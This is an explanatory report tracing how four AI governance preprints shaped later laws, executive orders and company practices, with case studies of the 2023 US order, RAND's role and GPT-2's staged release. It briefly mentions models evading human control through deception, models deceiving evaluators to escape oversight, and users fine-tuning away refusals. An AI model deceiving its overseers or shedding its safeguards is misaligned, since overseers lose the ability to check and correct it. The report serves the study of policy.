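# What governments and AI companies adopted from four multi-author AI governance reports, 2018 to 2026

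## The four reports and the policies they are compared with

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and informal norms that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Around 2018, much of it was ethics principles that nobody enforced. By late 2026, it included a binding European Union regulation, state laws in California and New York, several US presidential orders, and published safety policies at the leading AI companies.

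During the same years, researchers wrote proposals for what such rules should contain. Four of these proposals, from 2018, 2020, May 2023 and July 2023, have between 21 and 59 authors each, including AI company staff, academics and think-tank researchers. All four are preprints, which means the authors posted them on the online archive arXiv without first passing a journal's peer review. They have no official authority. Any effect they had came from people reading them or from the authors bringing the ideas to their jobs.

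Adoption and influence are separate questions. Adoption means that a policy or company practice does what a report proposed, whatever the reason, and it can be full, partial or absent. Influence means there is evidence that the report helped to cause the adoption. A government can adopt a proposal without any official having read the report, since audits, licences and accident reporting existed in other industries long before anyone suggested them for AI.

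### Who wrote them

The malicious-use report is Brundage, Avin and colleagues' *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), which has 26 authors. Seven listed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, as an affiliation, four listed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and three worked at OpenAI. The rest came from several universities, the cybersecurity firm Endgame, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The report covers deliberate harm by criminals, terrorists or governments who use AI to attack digital, physical or political security,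 with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers who cut corners on safety.

The verifiable-claims report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), appeared two years later with the same two lead authors and a much larger group of co-authors. It has 59 authors and 30 listed institutions. Ten authors listed OpenAI, five Google and one Intel; most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. The report starts from the complaint that companies had published many ethics principles that outsiders had no way to check. It points out that people who board an aeroplane trust the laws, institutions and technology around it rather than the manufacturer's advertising. The report therefore looks for ways to support "verifiable claims", which it defines as falsifiable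 statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. For example, a regulator might want to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, or a company might want to know that its competitors follow the same safety practices it does.

The extreme-risks paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), deals with a newer kind of system, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data, and people use them for many different tasks. Of the paper's 21 authors, 13 worked at three leading developers (ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic). The others came from universities and from small policy and safety organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center. The paper uses "extreme" to mean damage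 on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" argues for two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully or against its developer's intent. The distinction matters because a model that could help build a weapon may still reliably refuse to, and a model with bad tendencies may lack the skill to do much damage.

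*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July 2023. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer or its research arm (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere). Two were lawyers at the firm Akin Gump, and most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes. The paper is written mainly with the United States in mind, and it argues that governments need to regulate the most capable models because companies cannot be relied on to regulate themselves. The argument rests on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop users from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release.

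In that paper, "frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed checks come before anyone knows what a model can do. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier as any development that pushes beyond existing capabilities, so that a regulator would not have to judge danger in advance. The extreme-risks paper's definition is closer to that one. It covers models that are near or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and differ from them in scale, design or behaviour.

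The four author lists overlap a good deal. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is the only person on all four. Miles Brundage is on three and appears in the acknowledgements of the fourth. Jack Clark and Allan Dafoe are on the first three, and Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung are on the last three. A proposal that appears in three of the reports is therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than it looks, because to some extent the same people made it each time. Several authors also moved into companies between reports. Dafoe, for example, listed Oxford and Yale in 2018 and Google DeepMind in 2023, and Leung listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 and OpenAI in 2023. Some authors later took government posts.

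### What they asked for

The malicious-use report has four high-level recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously (dual-use meaning that the same technique serves good and bad ends), let it affect what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications.
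3. The field should identify best practices in areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them.
4. The field should bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including civil society, national security experts and the general public.

The first two recommendations address a loop that had worried workshop participants. Policymakers with little technical understanding write poor rules, while researchers avoid the topic for fear that it will tarnish their field or invite premature regulation, which leaves policymakers no better informed. The first recommendation adds that policymakers should not impede research unless the benefits are commensurate.

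The report's four priority research areas contain more concrete ideas. One area is learning from cybersecurity. Its main example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owners find the flaws first. This area also covers confidential reporting of AI vulnerabilities and security features in AI chips. Another area is openness, including whether some research should go through a risk assessment before publication and whether companies might offer a capability as a service without sharing the technical details. The question of openness later became an argument about open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. The other two areas are a culture of responsibility among researchers (education, ethical standards and whistleblower protection) and a mix of technological and policy solutions, including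 monitoring inputs to AI such as hardware, talent and data.

The verifiable-claims report is much tidier. It has ten numbered recommendations in three groups, and each one names somebody who should act.

| No. | Group | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutions | A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits |
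| 2 | Institutions | Organisations developing AI | Run red teaming exercises and share practices and tools for them |
| 3 | Institutions | AI developers | Pilot bounties for people who find bias and safety flaws |
| 4 | Institutions | AI developers | Share more information about AI incidents |
| 5 | Software | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses |
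| 6 | Software | Organisations developing AI and research funders | Support research into interpretability, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
| 7 | Software | AI developers | Develop, share and use tools for privacy-preserving machine learning |
| 8 | Hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or best practices for secure hardware |
| 9 | Hardware | One or more AI labs | Measure the computing power of a single project in great detail |
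| 10 | Hardware | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding of computing power for academic researchers |

A third-party or external audit is an assessment of a model or developer by an independent body whose judgement others can rely on. An audit trail is a log of how people built and used a system, detailed enough to reconstruct what went wrong. Interpretability research studies why a model produces its outputs.

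Shevlane and colleagues make four recommendations to frontier AI developers and four to policymakers. Developers should invest in research on evaluations for extreme risks, and write internal policies for conducting them, reporting the results and responding to them. They should also give outside researchers access to models and other support, and educate policymakers. Policymakers could track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, perhaps through a formal reporting process. They could invest in organisations that carry out external safety evaluations, and mandate external audits of highly capable models and of their developers' risk assessments. They could also build extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment, including a rule that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks.

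The body of the paper goes further than the closing list. It describes a workflow in which test results inform decisions before, during and after training, and the developer delays or pauses a training run if the results are worrying. It also suggests that a mature system could require an outside auditor or a regulator to approve a risky run before it starts.

In the frontier-regulation paper the proposals come in two layers. Three building blocks describe the machinery of a regulatory regime: a process for developing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what frontier developers are doing (disclosure, monitoring, whistleblower protection), and ways to make developers comply. The options for compliance run from voluntary certification through a supervisory authority with power to fine, up to government licences for deploying and perhaps developing frontier models. The other layer is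 what developers would actually have to do, and it has four core safety standards:

1. Conduct thorough risk assessments, informed by evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability (how reliably it does what its user or developer intends).
2. Bring in external experts to scrutinise the model independently.
3. Follow standardised protocols that link the assessed risk to whether and how the model goes out.
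4. Monitor new information about the model after release, and repeat the assessment when something significant turns up.

The authors add five practices they consider nascent, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between models and protecting frontier models with state-of-the-art security.

These measures need a rule for which models they cover, and the paper's appendix discusses counting computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total FLOP used in training measures how much computing power a model took. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The paper gives 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example, and the same figure appears in a US order three months later.

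### How firm the wording is

The 2018 report describes its work as exploratory, so its proposals should not all be read as demands. It mainly identifies topics that deserve more study, and it avoids "highly specific" proposals that might turn out to be unworkable. Most of the ideas in its four research areas are questions. On publication, for example, it asks whether pre-publication risk assessment would be appropriate or premature, without answering. Near the end, the report says that people can and should act on its recommendations today, but the actions it lists are mostly experimenting, learning, starting dialogues and speeding up research on defences.

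The 2020 verifiable-claims report uses firmer wording than the earlier report but makes smaller requests. All ten of its recommendations contain the word "should", yet they include a task force to research audits (recommendation 1), a pilot bounty programme (recommendation 3), and careful measurement of one project (recommendation 9). A coalition could carry out the literal text of recommendation 1 in full without anyone auditing an AI system, and a developer that ran a permanent bounty programme would exceed recommendation 3.

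The 2023 papers make firmer recommendations to companies than to governments. Shevlane and colleagues write that frontier developers "should" do four things, and that policymakers "should consider" building up governance infrastructure and "could" do four other things. Anderljung and colleagues say that self-regulation will not be enough and that government intervention will be needed, but they are much less definite about its form. They think licensing, their strongest option, is warranted only for the highest-risk activities where other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that imposing it on the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively. They also describe their four core standards as an "initial set". A government that only set up a voluntary standards process would have adopted part of what the paper describes but ignored its central argument.

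Being listed as an author did not always mean endorsing the whole report. The malicious-use report notes that workshop participants do not necessarily endorse all its findings, and it acknowledges "many disagreements" among its authors. In the verifiable-claims report, authorship does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report, except for the five corresponding authors. The frontier-regulation paper has the broadest disclaimer, which says that authorship does not imply endorsement of all claims by the individual or any endorsement by the individual's organisation. The extreme-risks paper has no such note on its front page or in its acknowledgements. These disclaimers limit what can be inferred from the authors' affiliations. The frontier-regulation paper discusses licences and has four authors with an OpenAI affiliation, but that does not show that OpenAI, or all four of them, supported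 licensing in July 2023.

### The policies

The policies below differ in legal force. A voluntary commitment is not legally binding. A US executive order instructs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. A statute or an EU regulation stays in force until a legislature changes it.

- April 2021: the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, more than two years before the frontier-regulation paper. The proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.
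- 21 July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, internal and external security testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the 2023 US order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, put its extent at more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities.
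- 1–2 November 2023: the UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China among them, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Beforehand it had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, an early step towards the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy saying which capabilities trigger which safeguards.
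- December 2023 and August 2024: EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has binding rules for high-risk systems and, for the most powerful models, duties on safety testing and incident reporting, as Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) summarises it.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked the 2023 US order on 20 January, his first day back in office, by Executive Order 14148, according to the note in CounselStack's copy of the US Code. A further order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to draw up an action plan.
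- July 2025: the European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.
- September and December 2025: California enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Also in December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
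- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 2026 US order. Developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a classified process for deciding which models count. The scheme is voluntary, and the order's text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, as Gungor (2026), in *Trump issues executive order for 30-day voluntary review of advanced AI*, reported.

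## How influence is told apart from coincidence

A policy may resemble an earlier report because officials took the idea from the report, got it from someone else, drew on an older source that the report also used, or reached the same view independently. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed, at least somewhat, that leading AI developers should assess risks before deploying a model. The same share supported third-party audits and red teaming. A government that consulted almost any of these experts would have heard similar proposals, even if nobody mentioned the paper.

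### What each kind of evidence can prove

A citation in an official document is the easiest evidence to check. It proves that whoever wrote the document knew of the report, and if it supports a particular measure, it suggests that they used the report to justify that measure. It does not prove that they got the idea there, because officials often look for references after making a decision. A missing citation is much weaker evidence. The 2023 US executive order cites none of the four reports, but executive orders cite statutes and earlier orders rather than research papers, so this would be expected even if the reports had influenced it. Citations by a report's own authors should not count as evidence of influence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls the frontier-regulation paper the most relevant source on its subject, but two of the five people who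 wrote *From Principles to Rules* had also co-written that paper.

Matching wording can be better evidence of influence than a citation if the words are unusual enough. "Red teaming" and "risk assessment" were ordinary terms in 2023, so finding them in two documents proves nothing. A long or slightly odd phrase is unlikely to appear in both by chance. Even then, the match shows only that one document drew on the other, directly or indirectly, or that both drew on an older one.

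Several authors took roles related to these policies. Jade Leung, an author of the verifiable-claims report and both 2023 papers, left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Paul Christiano, an author of the extreme-risks paper, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Among them, Yoshua Bengio, another author of the extreme-risks paper, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, and Markus Anderljung, the first-listed author of the frontier-regulation paper, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management.

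Appointments like these show that someone who knew a report was in a position to act on it. Christiano was appointed more than five months after Biden signed the 2023 US order, so his appointment cannot explain anything in that order. The EU appointments are stronger evidence because those experts wrote the text of the code. But the experts would have brought the same opinions to the work even if they had never published them in a preprint, and governments that already agreed with those opinions may have picked them for that reason.

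Testimony about drafting comes from people who took part or from reporters who spoke to them. It is the most direct evidence but often the least neutral. Participants may exaggerate their role to look important or play it down to avoid a scandal, and their opponents also have motives to misrepresent it.

Dates can rule out influence but cannot prove it. If a government had already adopted a measure, or someone had already proposed it in detail, a later report was not its source. Publication dates are only a rough guide, though. Some people knew the contents of the frontier-regulation paper before July 2023 because they had attended a workshop on a draft.

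### The grades

Adoption has three grades:

- Full adoption means that a policy or company practice does everything the report asked for, and applies to everyone the report meant it to cover.
- Partial adoption means that it does some of this, covers fewer developers, or is voluntary where the report wanted a legal duty.
- None means that no policy or practice does what the report asked.

Modest requests are easier to adopt in full than ambitious ones, so a high grade does not mean a policy made anybody much safer. A repealed measure counts as adopted for as long as it was in force, which was less than 15 months for the 2023 US order.

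Influence has four grades:

- Documented influence requires an official document that cites the report in support of the measure, or a statement on the record by someone who worked on the measure that the report shaped it.
- Matching wording means that a distinctive phrase from the report recurs in the policy, the report came first, and there is no known older source for the phrase.
- Timing only means that the report came first and the policy does something similar, but nothing else connects them.
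- Independent origin means that the measure, or a specific proposal for it, existed before the report or has another known source.

Different parts of one measure can have different grades. An author's government post is not enough to earn a grade, but it makes a match in wording more persuasive as evidence of influence. Even when a measure originated independently, a report may have had some effect by making an old idea more popular, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

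### A worked example: section 3(k) of the 2023 US order

The 2023 US order imposed duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". Its definition of the term, in section 3(k), lists dangerous things such a model might do. The frontier-regulation paper also lists four examples of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

All four examples are already in the paper's first version, dated 6 July 2023, so they were not copied from the order. The table compares that version with the order's text in the Federal Register, because the version now in general use is dated 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order.

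| Capability | Frontier-regulation paper, first version | 2023 US order, section 3(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Substantially easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Cyber offence | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
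| Evading control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | "highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation" | Not listed |

The item on evading control is nearly identical in the order and the paper. The order has "or" where the paper has "and", and it adds "or oversight". The paper uses similar words elsewhere, when it mentions models that deceive their evaluators "to evade oversight or control". I would not expect two groups of writers to independently write a phrase as clumsy as "through means of deception and obfuscation".

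The cyber item matches the paper's footnote on the subject, which warns of harm from "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation", more closely than it matches the main text. The weapons item is weaker evidence of influence. Both texts refer to non-experts who design and synthesise weapons, but those are the obvious words for the subject. The order also adds radiological and nuclear weapons and includes acquiring or using a weapon, whereas the paper's example is limited to making new ones.

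Disinformation is the item on Anderljung and colleagues' list that is missing from the order's definition of a dangerous model. The order's drafters were aware of it, since the order names it in section 1 among the harms of irresponsible AI use and promises in section 2 ways to label AI-generated content. Leaving it out of the definition was not quite a rejection of the paper's advice, because Anderljung and colleagues describe their list as a few salient possibilities and say that their definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for regulators to use.

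The rest of section 3(k) can be traced to other sources. The order describes a model "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision" (learning from raw data without human labels). The paper uses very similar words in a footnote, but it is quoting an older definition of "foundation model" by Stanford researchers, which the order could also have drawn on. The order's phrase about risks to "national economic security, national public health or safety" is stock language from the USA PATRIOT Act's definition of critical infrastructure. The order cites that act two definitions earlier, so its drafters were evidently willing to reuse existing text.

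The definition also requires a dual-use foundation model to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper's definition has no such requirement, and the paper suggests looking at training computation instead. The US telecommunications agency NTIA later pointed out that AI researchers usually use the term "foundation model" without any minimum number of parameters.

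The order also covers models that someone could "easily" modify to make them dangerous. Paul Scharre explained why in annotations that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) published three days after the signing. He wrote that users can often modify a trained model for a few hundred dollars and can train away its refusals of dangerous requests. The paper makes a similar point in different words. It counts a general model as frontier AI if fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) could make it a severe risk in some narrow field.

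On the scale above, the list of capabilities is a partial adoption with matching wording. The words about broad data and self-supervision have an independent origin, and the clause on modified models is linked by timing only. These grades don't cover the duties that the order placed on developers, because a drafter can take a definition from one document and the rules from another.

### RAND's part in the order

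The main rival explanation is influence from the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation that works mostly for the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had also held White House posts in technology and national security.

Public knowledge of RAND's role comes largely from a Politico investigation of December 2023 and the political argument that followed. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that a few days before the order was signed, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial"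 written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the duties for developers of dual-use foundation models.

The letter is partisan. Its author accuses the Biden administration of planning to use AI rules for censorship. The author also asks RAND to explain its role in detail, and so evidently did not know all the facts. But nobody in this exchange denied that RAND took part, and the dispute was over how much RAND wrote.

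In RAND testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 19 April that the government should use the Defense Production Act to have companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and the 2023 US order used it to require reports of this kind. Matheny spoke eleven weeks before the frontier-regulation paper appeared, so the idea of using this law has an origin independent of the paper.

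Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, went further on 19 September, six weeks before the order. He proposed six actions:

1. Make the owners of large computing clusters report them to the government, secure them and check who their customers are.
2. Require developers of the largest models to protect them from theft (he suggested a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations).
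3. Require independent assessments of these models, with red-team tests during training and a safety review before deployment.
4. Create a legally protected way for companies and agencies to share safety problems.
5. Make sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines check their customers.
6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences.

Cruz overstates the match when he writes in his letter that the order "captures" all six of Alstott's actions. Under the third, the government or an assessor could hold back an unsafe model until its developer had fixed it. The order made companies report their safety test results but gave nobody that power, and Cruz mentions only duties to submit records and reports when he describes section 4.

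In his testimony, Alstott warned of bioweapons, cyberweapons and nuclear weapons, but did not mention disinformation. Section 3(k) of the order likewise adds nuclear weapons and leaves out disinformation, so its coverage is closer to his testimony than to the paper. Alstott also wrote about AI reducing the "barriers" to biological attacks, and the order refers to lowering the "barrier of entry". The order's odd phrase about deception and obfuscation does not appear in his testimony.

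I suspect that somebody working on the definition, at RAND or in the White House, adapted the paper's list. In that case the paper would have had its effect through RAND's involvement, and the two explanations would be compatible. The phrase may instead have come from an unpublished text that both groups had seen. Ideas moved in the other direction too, since the frontier-regulation paper quotes Matheny at length in support of licensing.

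The paper may also have had influence through CNAS. Two of its authors, Anderljung and Tim Fist, listed CNAS as an affiliation, and the paper thanks Scharre for feedback. Two weeks after the paper came out, CNAS (2023) published comments on the White House science office's national AI priorities, with recommendations for managing the risks of "frontier AI". This shows that people close to the paper were addressing the White House that month, but not that anyone there acted on the recommendations.

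### Practices that companies already had

A company policy that matches the frontier-regulation paper may not have come from it. The paper had several authors from AI companies, and those companies were already doing part of what it recommends. Its section on outside scrutiny refers readers to the existing processes of two leading developers. The paper also says that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm more likely, and it notes that OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 this way.

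So if OpenAI invited outside testers in 2024, the paper was not the reason it started. The paper itself suggests that developers try out practices, that the useful ones become standards, and that some standards become law. When a practice began inside a company, the grade for that company should be independent origin. The paper may still have helped spread the practice to other companies or to governments, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

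### How "frontier AI" spread

The term "frontier AI" caught on quickly in 2023. It appeared in the extreme-risks paper in May and in the title of the frontier-regulation paper in July. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it hosted the summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. RAND's vocabulary also changed between April, when Matheny spoke of "large AI models", and September, when Alstott spoke of "frontier models".

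The two papers may have spread the word "frontier", but it may also have been popular inside the companies already. Staff from three of the Forum's four founders co-wrote the July paper, and the fourth, Anthropic, had an author on the May paper. Schuett and colleagues date the UK government's shift in attention towards frontier AI to early 2023, before either paper came out.

The definitions provide a little more evidence. Schuett and colleagues use the one from the 2024 Seoul summit, which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They call it a minor variation on the Bletchley definition. It doesn't mention danger, whereas the July paper included potential danger to public safety in its definition, so governments took up the term in that paper's title but not its definition. The British version is closer to the May paper, which also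 compared a model with the best existing ones. I would grade the term as timing only.

The term "frontier AI" has stayed in use despite objections. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge one, a 2024 article by Gina Helfrich whose title calls for readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 US order created a category of "covered frontier models", and some of the order's tasks are similar to those in the 2023 order. By 2026, officials could have picked up the term from earlier government documents or from the companies, so its use in the order adds little evidence that the papers had influence.

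### Shared funders and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry steers the rules or officials meant to control it. Critics of the 2023 US order made this charge by pointing to funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the organisation was funding fellows in government offices that work on AI rules. Many of the people Politico interviewed called this a conflict of interest.

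RAND received money from the same funder. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Cruz wrote in his letter that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risk, but the grant page lists broader purposes, including a graduate school and a centre for China studies. The frontier-regulation paper also thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October gift, for feedback. The funder therefore had contact with both groups, which makes it more plausible that their ideas had a common source.

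A charge of capture requires a link to an AI company, and critics found one in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. From 2019 to 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank founded by Matheny. While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, one of the center's senior staff, to help with AI policy, under a law that lets universities lend people to the government. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. Cruz concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors.

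Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that a donor with ties to a think tank does not necessarily dictate its staff's opinions, because donors often pick people who already agree with them. I think that is the weak point in Cruz's argument. The grants, the investment and the jobs are documented, but he does not show that anyone wrote a provision to please a funder. The record does support a milder complaint, which the newspaper also reports, that rich donors can make some opinions much louder in Washington than others.

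Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned of regulatory capture almost four months before the order. They wrote that a regulator with too little expertise will depend on the companies it oversees for information, and that regulation can increase the power of established firms even when the regulator is competent. They suggested involving a wide range of interest groups, relying on independent experts, reviewing the rules regularly and rotating staff. They also wanted governments to invest heavily in attracting people who understand the most advanced AI, and praised a programme that places technologists as advisers in Congress.

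The two sides disagree most sharply about that last remedy. The paper treats experts in government as a protection against capture, while Cruz sees them as the means of it, at least when an interested donor pays for them. Both can be right, because in 2023 many of the people who understood these models well worked for the companies or for organisations with the same few funders. The paper also recommends a "cooling off" period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated, but it does not propose one for people moving from a company into government, as Leung, one of its authors, soon did.

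## Limits on publishing research and releasing models

In 2018, AI researchers normally published their methods, and often their code and trained models too. When they held something back, they usually wanted to protect intellectual property or stop another group from beating them to a result. The malicious-use report raised security as another possible reason to sometimes delay publication or not publish at all. Computer security researchers who found a flaw in important software already gave its developer time to fix it before describing the flaw in public.

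### What the malicious-use report proposed

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish their work and in how much detail. They can publish anything from a vague description to a trained model with source code and tutorials. The less they share, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the result, which slows down criminals but also legitimate users. The report gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful for fraud and disinformation. It imagined institutions that could hold back such work until safeguards existed, while still crediting the researchers for doing it first.

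Under central access licensing, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and users send it requests. The developer can forbid malicious uses in its terms, and can limit the number of requests, which would make mass phishing harder. Companies already sold image recognition this way in 2018. The report noted that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model by querying it, and that the arrangement concentrates power in the companies that run it. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

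The report also suggested sharing particularly hazardous capabilities only with trusted organisations, and its main example was automated hacking. Organisations might qualify by having good security routines or agreeing to random inspections. They would study the capability together and publish it if they concluded that wider access would do no harm.

The report warned companies not to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was competition, and it called on anyone who restricted publication to explain why in public. It also said that limits on sharing code probably could not fully succeed on their own, because well-resourced attackers could steal unpublished code.

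### GPT-2

In OpenAI's 2018 post on the malicious-use report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, three employees listed pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing as potential solutions, and the company tried both a year later.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles and spam. OpenAI called the decision to withhold it an experiment and said it was unsure this was the right choice. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped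 to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

The company did not announce a staged release in February. It promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. OpenAI then released the remaining versions over the next six months:

| Month in 2019 | Size of model released | What came with it |
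|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, including the results of monitoring for misuse |

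OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger GPT-2 models under negotiated legal agreements or through a secure interface. In an experiment by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected some of the GPT-2 articles, to imitate a disinformation campaign. OpenAI also reported that software could identify generated text with accuracy in the low to mid 90s percent, but a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9%.

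These results were reasons for caution, but there was little evidence of actual misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse in publicly accessible forums. These people showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought that media attention to its own announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

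Such monitoring can miss a lot. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. It is also unclear whether withholding the best version prevented any misuse. Misuse may have been rare because that version was unavailable, or because writing spam with GPT-2 still took more effort than it was worth.

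By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, Solaiman and colleagues no longer considered secrecy a valid strategy, because a motivated group could replicate the results anyway.

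#### The argument over withholding it

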